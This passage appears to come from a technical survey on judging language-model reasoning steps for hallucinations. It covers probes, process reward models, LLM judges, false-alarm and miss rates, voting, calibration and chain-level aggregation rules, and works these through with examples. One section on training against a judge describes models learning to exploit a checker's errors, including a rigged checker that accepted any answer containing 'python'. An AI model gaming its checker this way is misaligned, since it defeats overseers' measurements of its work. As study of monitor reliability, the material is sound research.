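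Suppose steps 1 to 4 of the canal chain lie at 0, 0.1, 2.1 and 2.0 along one of these directions. Steps 3 and 4 are about equally far from the centre, but step 3 moved by 2.0 and step 4 by 0.1, so the movement identifies step 3 as the one with the wrong date. The name "transport" comes from the theory behind the method, which scores a movement by how far it must be shifted to match the set of correct movements. For a single movement, this score is the squared distance from their average, plus a constant.

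The teacher can't work as a detector because it needs the answers in advance. Alvarez and Baheri therefore train a "student", a recurrent network that takes only the raw hidden states as input and learns from both the labels and the teacher's probabilities. The student reads the chain in both directions, so it can judge a step only after the model has finished writing it all.

In the next table, "unfamiliar" means the student trained on the other three datasets. First-error accuracy is how often the student correctly identifies the first error.

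| Dataset | Linear probe, AUC | Student, AUC | Student on unfamiliar data, AUC | Student, first-error accuracy | On unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 67.8 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 34.4% | 38.7% |
| PRM800K | 91.3 | 99.8 | 51.3 | 92.9% | 9.7% |
| HaluEval | 78.6 | 88.4 | 58.3 | 78.6% | 59.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.0 | 96.5 | 51.4 | 96.8% | 50.4% |

The student beats an ordinary linear probe on every familiar dataset. But on ProcessBench, its first-error accuracy is 34.4%, compared with 46.3% for a baseline that uses only the model's uncertainty about each token. On two of the unfamiliar datasets, the student's AUC is close to chance. The student also fails when applied to a model it wasn't trained on, where its AUC drops from about 94 to between 33 and 59. This is less surprising, since different models do not share a coordinate system.

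The teacher keeps an AUC above 90 across models and scores between 59 and 91 on unfamiliar datasets. Alvarez and Baheri conclude that the geometric signal transfers and that the student fails to capture it. These scores are weak evidence for that, because the teacher's second operation reveals part of the answer. Alvarez and Baheri label every step after the first error as wrong, so only steps 1 and 2 of the canal chain would define the centre. Even if all eight vectors were random, the squared distance of those two from the centre would on average be a third of that of the other six, because the centre is the average of those two.

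### Falsehood or the labeller's habits

Lu and colleagues trained and tested their probe on Claude's labels, so it may have learned patterns in Claude's labelling instead of signs of falsehood. Finding out which it learned requires labels from a different source.

Ni and colleagues came closer to such a test. They trained probes for Qwen3-8B on its solutions to mathematics problems, using step labels from either Qwen3-8B itself or DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test steps. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve. Random scoring would give an area roughly equal to the base rate.

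| Judge | Mathematics | Planning and general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on Qwen3-8B's labels | 0.498 | 0.667 |
| Probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels | 0.488 | 0.639 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 |

The probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels did slightly worse, although it should have had an advantage if the probes had mainly learned their labeller's labelling patterns. This result is encouraging, but the two labellers may share patterns, and both saw the correct final answer. DeepSeek-R1's labels agreed with human labels on 95% of steps from PRM800K and about 90% elsewhere.

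The probes also worked on planning and general questions after training only on mathematics, unlike Alvarez and Baheri's student. More varied training may help. Probes that Ni and colleagues trained on varied questions scored 0.578 outside mathematics, compared with 0.525 for probes trained on the same number of similar questions. Transfer was weaker when Qwen3-32B wrote free-form reasoning. The probe narrowly beat the PRM outside mathematics, scoring 0.558 against 0.532, but did worse on mathematics, scoring 0.631 against 0.748.

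Labels computed by a program avoid a labeller's habits. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* used such labels for arithmetic and true-or-false logic, with the same Llama-3.1-8B model that Lu and colleagues studied. Two simple probes on each step's average hidden state reached AUCs of only 53 to 54 on these tasks, and 56 on grade-school word problems labelled by a language model. A classifier that traced how the model's components influenced one another reached 92 on arithmetic, so the model's internals contained information about the errors. This classifier scored 70 on the word problems when trained on them, but 57 when trained on arithmetic alone.

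The gap between 53 and Lu and colleagues' 88 does not prove that their probe learned Claude's habits, because the tasks and token weighting also differ. In addition, the computational-graph study removed all steps after the first error, whereas Lu and colleagues' data keeps them. A probe can therefore score higher on their data by detecting that a chain has already gone wrong, which is easier than finding the step where the mistake first occurs.

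In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning chain's final answer was right. The probe reached an AUC of 0.81, but a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.77 to 0.78. They also trained probes to find the step after which new continuations almost never reached the right answer. No single probe did better than a rule that always guessed a fixed fraction of the way through the chain. This result shows why a probe needs to be compared with simple rules based on length and position. It does not rule out a useful hallucination probe, because the step they looked for need not contain the first falsehood, and its labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations per tested position.

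The same study found that two probes could rank chains in opposite orders from the same hidden states. It compared wrong chains that had become unrecoverable partway through with wrong chains that could still have been rescued. One probe gave the unrecoverable chain the higher chance of being correct in 76% of pairs, and a probe trained differently did so in 40%. Subhnil and colleagues changed several parts of the training at once, so they could not tell which change caused the reversal.

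Some errors would be hard to detect even with perfect labels. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studied hallucinations that models learn from misleading correlations in their training data. Models often state these falsehoods with high confidence, and probes of their internal states have trouble detecting them. If a model had firmly learned the false date of 1859 for the opening of the Suez Canal, its hidden states at step 3 might look much like those for a true date.

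## Measuring and reducing a judge's errors

Prompted judges, PRMs and probes all make errors, at rates that depend partly on which model produced the reasoning. A published score is therefore a poor substitute for testing the judge on the model that the detector will monitor. That test should estimate the false-alarm rate f and the miss rate m separately, because they can change independently and they affect the detector differently.

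### Estimating f and m

1. Give the monitored model a random sample of the questions it will face in use, and split its chains into steps exactly as the detector will.
2. Have people label every step without seeing the judge's verdicts. Labelling only the flagged steps would show the judge's precision but none of its misses.
3. Run the judge with the prompt, context and threshold it will have in use. If the threshold needs tuning, tune it on other chains.
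4. Calculate f from the sound steps and m from the hallucinated ones.

The estimate of m is usually the less precise one because hallucinated steps are rarer than correct ones. Suppose people label 1,000 steps and the example judge's observed error rates happen to equal its true rates.

| Base rate | Hallucinated steps | 95% interval for f | 95% interval for m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 125 | 8% to 12% | 14% to 28% |
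| 2% | 20 | 8% to 12% | 8% to 42% |

At a base rate of 2%, people would have to label about 6,250 steps to know m as precisely as in the top row. These intervals also assume that the steps are independent, but steps from one chain share a question and often a mistake, so the real uncertainty is larger. A simple remedy is to resample whole chains when computing the interval. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) resample whole episodes for the same reason in *AndroidFlux*, a benchmark of how phone-operating agents recover from mistakes.

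A judge with a good average score can also be weak at the steps where the monitored model tends to go wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors in ProcessBench come within the first few steps. In Fan and colleagues' agent trajectories, many first errors on question-answering tasks come at step 1, often from a malformed tool call, while first errors in long customer-service conversations tend to come later. Lu and colleagues' probe caught only about a third of early hallucinations, so it would suit the customer-service conversations better than the question-answering tasks.

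A judge's miss rate can also depend on the type of error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The judge accepted the step without mentioning the gap. A judge that reliably catches wrong sums may still pass most steps of this kind, and a single miss rate would not show it. However, splitting the sample by error type makes each estimate less precise. If the 125 hallucinated steps in the table fall equally into five types, the interval for each type's miss rate runs from about 9% to 39%.

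### What ProcessBench's F1 leaves out

ProcessBench's F1 is the harmonic mean of a, the share of faulty solutions in which the judge locates the first error exactly, and c, the share of correct solutions it accepts:

F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

The usual F1, which Lu and colleagues report, combines precision and recall, unlike the ProcessBench version, which Pandit and colleagues call "balanced F1" to avoid confusion. Balanced F1 penalises one-sided judges, since a judge that accepts everything scores zero.

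Judges with the same F1 score can behave very differently. In the strictness experiments of Zhou and colleagues, FARE-20B had an F1 of 41.5 on Hard2Verify both with one check per solution and with a majority vote over four checks. But the single check rejected 24% of the correct solutions and the vote only 14%, which matters to anyone who has to deal with false alarms.

The share a also differs from the share of faulty chains on which a detector would raise an alarm. If the error is at step 3 and the judge marks step 4, the answer counts as wrong, although a detector would still have raised the alarm, only one step late.

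Chain length also affects the score. To locate an error at step 3, the example judge must pass two sound steps and flag the third, which it does with probability 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.65 if its mistakes are independent. It accepts a correct chain of eight steps with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, giving an F1 of 52. If the chains have 18 steps and the error is still at step 3, the F1 falls to 24, although f and m haven't changed. An F1 from a benchmark with short solutions is therefore a poor guide to how well the judge will do on a model that writes long ones.

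### Results on harder material

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, scores only 37.3 at finding the first error on Hard2Verify.

Hard2Verify has harder problems and solutions. It contains 200 solutions, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or followed from an earlier mistake. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong. The table gives balanced F1 for three tasks.

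| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Pandit and colleagues also report the ordinary mean of the two accuracies, and this makes it possible to recover the accuracies themselves. If M is the ordinary mean and H the harmonic mean, they are

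M ± √(M(M − H))

By this calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro flags about 12% of correct steps and misses 21% of wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 flags 2.5% and misses 56%, and Llama-3.3-70B flags 1.6% and misses 90%. GPT-5's error rates are about 6% and 21%, but we can't tell from the averages which is which. The weak judges accept nearly every step, so their low false-alarm rates don't indicate that they judge well.

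The wording of the question also affects a judge's score. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first step judged "wrong" as the answer, GPT-5's first-error score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, but the score of one open model, Seed-OSS-36B, fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, covers 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories of tool-using agents. People labelled each step "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect", and step accuracy is the share of steps to which the judge gives the same label. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the judge finds the first incorrect step, or rightly finds none. The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning on, reached 81.6% step accuracy but 65.8% first-error accuracy. Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake causes many later ones, which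 a judge can recognise more easily than the original mistake.

For comparison with the 81.6%, a judge that called every step correct would score about 63% overall and about 77% on the BFCL function-calling tasks, based on the published label shares. On BFCL, GPT-5.2 scored 71.6%, below that baseline, and the best judge scored 81.8%. The best judges may also have little room to improve, because a separate group of annotators who relabelled 100 trajectories without seeing any model's suggestions matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

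The judges in both benchmarks date from early 2026 or before, and newer models would probably do better.

### From the flag rate to the hallucination rate

The base rate matters as much for these agents as for Lu and colleagues' chains, where the example judge's precision fell from 84% on Llama's steps to 56% on DeepSeek's. In AgentProcessBench, 64.6% of steps are incorrect in failed HotpotQA trajectories, but 3.8% are in successful BFCL ones. If f and m stayed at 0.1 and 0.2 in both, 94% of flags would be right in the former and 24% in the latter.

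With known error rates, one can work back from the share of steps flagged, q, to the share that are really hallucinated, b. The flags consist of hallucinations caught and sound steps wrongly flagged:

q = (1 − m)b + f(1 − b)

Solving for b gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

b = (q − f) / (1 − f − m)

If the example judge flags 25% of steps, the estimate of b is (0.25 − 0.10)/0.70 = 21.4%. The denominator is the discrimination gap from the first section. As this gap shrinks, small errors in q, f or m produce large errors in the estimate of b, and at zero the flag rate carries no information about b.

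Suppose the 25% comes from 1,000 monitored steps, and f and m come from the 1,000 labelled steps in the top row of the interval table. The 95% interval for b is then about 16% to 26%. Monitoring 100,000 steps would narrow it only to about 18% to 25%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. A flag rate below f gives a negative estimate. For example, a flag rate of 8% would give −3%, which means either that hallucinations are very rare or that f has fallen since it was measured.

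The correction estimates how common hallucinations are overall. It does nothing to show which of the flagged steps are the false alarms.

### When the monitored model changes

All of this assumes that f and m stay constant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that developers use to train models. It reports that one judge's miss rate, the share of wrong responses it failed to reject, rose from 32% to 83% as the model it was judging became stronger.

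In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. This compares two different models, not stages in the training of one, and the judge gave a single verdict on each solution. Still, Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once, and the pattern held for nearly all the judges and in other subjects.

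They attribute this to weak models making visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution. Pandit and colleagues found something similar for single steps. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught mistakes by Claude, the weakest of the three, more easily than mistakes by the other two.

False alarms depend more on the difficulty of the problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct solutions rejected in the same study rose from 0.6% in the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% in the hardest. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, and Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. The false-alarm rate f can therefore rise when the problems get harder, even if the model stays the same.

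Using a judge's old error rates after the model it checks is upgraded can be badly misleading. Suppose the new model still hallucinates in 21.4% of steps, but its mistakes are subtler and the example judge now misses half of them. The judge would flag 18.6% of steps instead of 25%, and correcting that figure with the old error rates would give 12%. The new model would appear to hallucinate a little over half as often as the old one, even though the true rate hadn't changed.

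Training a model against the judge creates a worse problem, because the model can learn to write whatever the judge wrongly accepts. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker was rigged to accept any answer containing "python". A model trained with it got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. In another study they cover, 43% of the reward a model had gained from a PRM disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a monitor, the equivalent is to label a fresh sample after every change to the model or its work.

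### Votes and shared mistakes

Moving a threshold, or steering a verifier's strictness, mostly trades one kind of error for the other. A majority vote can reduce both. If each of three independent judges has an error rate e, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens with probability

3e² − 2e³

A majority vote among three copies of the example judge would cut f from 0.10 to 0.028 and m from 0.20 to 0.104 if their errors were independent. Voting would not reduce either rate if the three always made the same mistakes.

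Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes for k judges:

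n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more such judges could not raise n above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Methods that weight the judges by accuracy, or estimate their error patterns, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. A panel can still help, because the average judge was right on only 67.5% of items and one may not know in advance which judge is best. The task differs from checking reasoning steps, and people disagree on many of its items.

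One can use a model from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) to see how such a correlation would affect the example judge. The model draws each item's difficulty from a beta distribution, so all judges are more likely to fail on the same items.

| Correlation between errors | f after voting | m after voting | All three miss a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.391 | 8.1% | 17.4% | 6.7% |
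| 1 | 10% | 20% | 20% |

At the correlation Kohli measured, unanimous misses are about eight times as common as they would be with independent judges, so most of the benefit of using several judges is lost.

Repeated checks by one model also miss the same errors. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Hard2Verify, a vote over eight checks by FARE-20B reduced the share of correct solutions rejected from 24% to 13%, but the share of first errors located stayed at 28%. Voting apparently reduced false alarms because they varied between checks, but it couldn't correct misses that recurred. Pandit and colleagues found that up to 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B were hardly better than one. Letting the same model reason longer in a single check raised its step-level balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9, so longer reasoning seems a better use of extra computation than repeated checks.

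When avoiding false alarms matters more than avoiding misses, it makes sense to require agreement. If two independent copies of the example judge must both flag a step, f is 1% but m is 36%. Lim and colleagues required agreement between two stages when locating agents' first errors. One stage proposes faulty steps, and a second checks each against the screen that followed. They tuned the system for precision over recall because a wrongly placed error would spoil every experiment that started from it. The system was correct on 90.8% of the steps it identified.

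Liu's own results are more encouraging about combining models. He had several models solve each problem separately and vote on the final answer. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, this vote chose the right answer from a fixed pool 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a vote over repeated samples from one model. The models all agreed on the same wrong answer for almost none of the competition mathematics problems, 3% of the graduate science questions and 14% of the ten-option questions in MMLU-Pro.

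The difference from Kohli's panel may be partly due to what the models vote on. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that get it wrong tend to disagree with one another, whereas judges that wrongly pass a step all return the same verdict. It may therefore be better to ask several models when the Suez Canal opened and compare their dates with the one in step 3 than to ask them whether step 3 is right. Liu tested only final answers, so the benefit for single steps is a conjecture.

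### Calibrating the scores

A judge that returns scores can also be wrong about its own reliability. Its scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the steps that score 0.9 are correct. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, use two common measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between score and success rate, weighting each group by its size:

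ECE = Σ (group's share of predictions) × |average score − success rate|

A judge can have a low ECE without being able to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. Suppose a PRM gives 600 steps a score of 0.9, of which 480 are correct, and 400 steps a score of 0.3, of which 120 are correct. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, and its Brier score is 0.186. A PRM that gave all 1,000 steps a score of 0.6 would have a perfect ECE of 0, because 60% of the steps are correct, but a worse Brier score of 0.24.

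Park and colleagues treat a process reward model's (PRM's) score as the chance that a particular model will reach the right answer from a given point. PRMs often overestimated this chance, especially for weak models and hard problems. A PRM receives only the text, so its score cannot account for the ability of the model that will continue it. To correct the scores for one model, Park and colleagues sampled continuations from many points in its reasoning chains and retrained the PRM's final layer to predict how often they reached the right answer.

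They trained it to return several quantiles instead of one number. For the quantile β, a prediction r and an observed success rate p, the loss is

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1 and a true rate of 0.4, predicting 0.6 gives a loss of 0.18, while predicting 0.2 gives a loss of only 0.02. The model therefore learns a conservative estimate, which the true rate should exceed about nine times in ten.

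One use is deciding how many solutions to sample. If each succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

Suppose the target probability C of getting at least one correct answer is 0.95. If a PRM estimates each sample's chance of success, p, at 0.5, five samples appear to be enough. If p is actually 0.2, five samples succeed only 67% of the time, and 14 are needed. Park and colleagues used calibrated scores to reduce the computation spent on easier problems while maintaining accuracy.

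Calibration does less to help a judge separate sound steps from hallucinated ones. An adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order changes neither the AUC nor the combinations of f and m that a threshold can produce. Calibration is useful to a detector because it allows a score of 0.9 to be read as a probability of about 90%.

The meaning of a score also depends on the base rate. Suppose a score corresponds to a 50% chance of hallucination on Llama's steps, where the odds of hallucination are 0.63 to 1. On DeepSeek's steps the odds are 0.16 to 1, about a quarter as high, so the same score would correspond to a chance of about 20%, even if the judge responded to hallucinated and sound steps in the same way for both models.

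### Learning which scores to trust

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a PRM called BetaPRM to estimate how reliable each of its scores is. They started from the randomness of Monte Carlo labels. If a model succeeds from some step 75% of the time, 16 continuations will produce 12 successes on average but could easily produce 10 or 14. An ordinary PRM learns to match whatever fraction of the continuations succeeded.

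BetaPRM returns two numbers for each step, a success probability μ and a concentration κ. Together they describe a beta distribution over the true success rate, with parameters

α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ

and a standard deviation of

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

Two steps can both have μ = 0.75 and deserve different degrees of trust. With κ = 3, σ is 0.22, and with κ = 47 it is 0.06. Training rewards the PRM for making the observed count K out of N continuations likely:

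P(K) = C(N, K) × B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N, and B is the beta function. The loss is low for a sharp prediction near the observed fraction and high for one far from it. A second term, |μ − K/N| × κ, further discourages confidence in bad predictions.

Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM and a standard PRM on the same visual reasoning data, using four base models. When choosing among 16 answers, BetaPRM penalized each solution for its share of uncertain steps. Averaged over four benchmarks, it chose the right answer 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points more often than the standard PRM.

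The system also uses σ to save computation. It samples a few solutions and stops if the best one's cautious score exceeds the optimistic score of every other solution. Otherwise, it returns to a doubtful step in a competing solution and tries new continuations from there. This used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and it improved accuracy.

BetaPRM detected wrong steps about as well as the standard PRM, so its gains came from identifying which scores to discount, not from lower f and m. A detector could similarly use σ to send uncertain steps to a slower, more accurate judge. But σ describes uncertainty about the success rate, so a false step that the completer nearly always corrects could get a high score and a small σ, and pass without a second check.

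## Combining step judgments with simple rules

An aggregation rule is a formula that turns many step judgments into one verdict on the chain. Most rules in use are simple. Suppose a PRM gives the canal chain the correctness scores below. The wrong date at step 3 scores low, and the correction at step 6 gets a middling score because it contradicts step 3.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
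| Score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The next table applies six common rules, with 0.5 as the threshold for both steps and chains. The last column shows the result if the model had stopped after step 5 and answered "five".

| Rule | Assumption | Full chain, answer "four" | Stopped at step 5, answer "five" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | One bad step spoils the chain | alarm | alarm |
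| Minimum score | One bad step spoils the chain | 0.30, alarm | 0.30, alarm |
| Product | Every step must be right | 0.13, alarm | 0.23, alarm |
| Mean | Good steps make up for bad ones | 0.82, no alarm | 0.81, no alarm |
| Last score | The last score reflects everything before it | 0.96, no alarm | 0.92, no alarm |
| Two or more flags | A single flag is probably the judge's mistake | no alarm | no alarm |

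The first two rows describe the same rule, since at least one score falls below the threshold exactly when the lowest score does. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) uses this rule to flag a whole response when any one step looks doubtful. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are, as in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, the product of the scores is the chance that the whole chain is correct.

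Each of the six rules gives both chains the same verdict, although only one chain ends with the right answer. The product is lower for the chain with the right answer because that chain has three more steps.

### How errors accumulate over a chain

Under the any-flag rule, a detector stays silent on a sound chain only if the judge passes every step. If false alarms at different steps are independent, this happens with probability (1 − f)^T in a chain of T steps, so the chain false-alarm rate is

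A = 1 − (1 − f)^T

| Steps in the chain | A if f = 0.1 | A if f = 0.01 | A if f = 0.0022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 8% | 2% |
| 23 | 91% | 21% | 5% |
| 32 | 97% | 28% | 7% |

In Lu and colleagues' data, Llama's chains average about 23 steps. The example judge is right about 90% of sound steps, yet it would raise a false alarm on 91% of sound 23-step chains. Solving the formula for f shows what it would take to hold A at 5%:

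f = 1 − (1 − A)^(1/T) = 1 − 0.95^(1/23) ≈ 0.0022

That allows one false alarm in about 450 sound steps. A stricter threshold could achieve this, but the judge would miss many more hallucinated steps. If the judge's underlying scores for sound and hallucinated steps followed two bell curves of equal width, reducing the false alarm rate f from 0.1 to 0.0022 would raise the miss rate m from 0.2 to about 0.77.

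Another option is to raise an alarm only when the judge flags several steps. On 23-step chains, requiring six flags lowers A to 2.3%. But if only one of the 23 steps is hallucinated, the six-flag rule raises an alarm just 5% of the time, hardly more often than on a sound chain. If eight steps are hallucinated, it raises one 94% of the time. Counting flags therefore works best when one mistake makes the judge flag many later steps.

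Naming the first error is harder than raising an alarm somewhere in the chain. If the first error is at step k, the judge must pass k − 1 sound steps and then flag the next one, which has probability

(1 − f)^(k−1) × (1 − m)

For the example judge, the probability that the first flag lands on the error falls from 0.65 when the error is at step 3, as calculated earlier, to 0.38 at step 8 and 0.08 at step 23. When the error is at step 8, the first flag comes too early 52% of the time and too late or never 10% of the time.

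Because of this compounding, an error rate too small to notice on short chains can become serious on long ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had language models check formal proofs whose correctness a program can determine. The ten best models' accuracy declined only gently as proofs grew to about 50 lines. On 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, four leading models of the time judged only 48% to 69% correctly. Since 41 of these proofs were correct, always answering "correct" would have scored 82%.

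Errors that are independent across lines could produce this pattern. With such errors, a judge that accepts 97% of sound 50-line proofs would accept about 60% of sound proofs with 839 lines, the average length of the long proofs. But the long proofs were also more deeply nested, so length may not fully explain the pattern.

### When a judge's errors cluster

Errors within one chain often have a common cause, so the independence assumption can fail. For example, a judge that misreads a question's notation may flag every step that uses it. Suppose the judge flags every step of 10% of sound chains and no steps in the others. The step false-alarm rate f is still 0.1, but A is 10% instead of the 91% calculated under independence. If every sound 23-step chain instead gets two or three false alarms, averaging 2.3, f is still 0.1 but A is 100%.

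Real judges probably fall in between. The table below uses the beta model from the comparison of several judges, except that the error rate now varies from chain to chain. The average rates are still f = 0.1 and m = 0.2.

| Correlation between errors in one chain | A on sound 23-step chains | Judge misses all five hallucinated steps in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.3% |
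| 0.53 | 30% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% |

Clustering reduces the number of chains with a false alarm, but it also makes the judge more likely to miss every error in a chain.

The value 0.53 comes from *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), which measured an automatic verifier's errors on sets of eight responses to the same prompt. At that correlation, eight responses provide about as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers that needed only a change of format, such as removing a degree sign, but ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 for fractions, intervals and other more structured answers. The paper measured correlation between separate responses, so the correlation between steps of one chain could be quite different.

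Measuring A requires running the complete detector on whole sound chains and counting how many trigger an alarm. Testing the judge on isolated steps is not enough, because the same f is compatible with any A from 10% to 100% on 23-step chains. Estimating an A of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 sound chains, which can be hard to collect from a weak model. In Lu and colleagues' data, only about 660 of Llama's chains ended with the right answer, and some of those contained mistakes that the model later corrected.

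ProcessBench provides whole-chain measurements of this kind. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen report that their 7-billion-parameter PRM wrongly flagged an error in 3.6% of correct solutions on grade-school problems, 9.6% on MATH, 14.5% on OlympiadBench and 17.0% on Omni-MATH. Like f, A rises as the problems get harder.

### What length does to each rule

Since no score exceeds 1, the product of the step scores never rises as a chain gets longer. If every step of a sound chain scores 0.95, the product drops below 0.5 at step 14 and reaches 0.31 at step 23. Taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of steps, gives the geometric mean, which stays at 0.95 however long the chain is.

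*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how this affects the choice among 32 solutions to a mathematics problem. The experiment deleted one step from a solution, rescored the edited version, and substituted it for another candidate. Deleting a step removes a factor from the product of step scores, so the product can rise even if the argument now has a gap. Across seven scoring models and two problem sets, the edit changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. On average, the selection also changed more often under the product than under the minimum (by 10.1 points) or the last score (by 12.7 points).

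The instability did not clearly reduce accuracy. With a Qwen PRM and unedited solutions, the product and the geometric mean both selected 447 right answers out of 500 on GSM8K. On MATH, the product selected 372 and the geometric mean selected 369. For that PRM, the difference in stability was also only one to two points, which could be due to chance.

Unlike the product, the mean doesn't fall just because a chain has more steps, but it can hide a fatal error. Suppose 22 steps of a 23-step chain score 0.95 and one false step scores 0.30. The mean is 0.92, which is higher than that of a sound chain whose steps all score 0.90. The geometric mean is only slightly more sensitive, at just over 0.90. A single error lowers either average less as the chain gets longer.

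The minimum does catch that error, but it depends on only one judgment. If the judge mistakenly gives one sound step 0.20, the minimum is 0.20 however good the other 22 scores are. Longer chains give the judge more chances to make such a mistake, so the minimum also tends to fall with length. This is why A grows with T under the any-flag rule.

### Mistakes that the model corrects

Under the any-flag rule, the minimum and the product, a later correction doesn't cancel an earlier flag. A flagged chain stays flagged under the first rule, and later steps can lower the minimum or the product but cannot raise them. This works for reporting whether a chain contains a false statement anywhere, but it is a problem for tracking the prefix state, which returns to sound at step 6 of the canal chain.

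Agents often correct their errors. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the errors in 50 failed agent trajectories. Besides the error that caused each failure, the annotators marked 331 others. The agents later repaired 205 of these (62%), while 104 persisted until the end. The other 22 went unrepaired but did no harm, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used. Successful trajectories may well have a higher share of repaired errors, since an error that persists is more likely to spoil the result.

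The mean can recover after a flag whether or not the model has corrected anything. If the canal chain had continued after step 5 with five true but irrelevant statements, each scoring 0.95, its mean would have risen from 0.81 to 0.88 with the wrong date still uncorrected.

If the judge scores all the reasoning so far, the last score can recover for the right reason. Such a judge would give a low score at step 5 and a high one at step 8. The PRM in the example scores each step separately, so its last score is high at both steps.

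### Comparisons on real judges

Most comparisons of aggregation rules measure how often they help select a correct final answer, which is only indirect evidence about detection. They suggest that the best rule depends on what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen found that, for choosing among eight solutions, the last step's score worked best with PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better with PRMs trained on labels from people or a language-model judge. A Monte Carlo score estimates the chance of success from the current step, so the last score already reflects the earlier steps, and multiplying the scores counts the same error several times.

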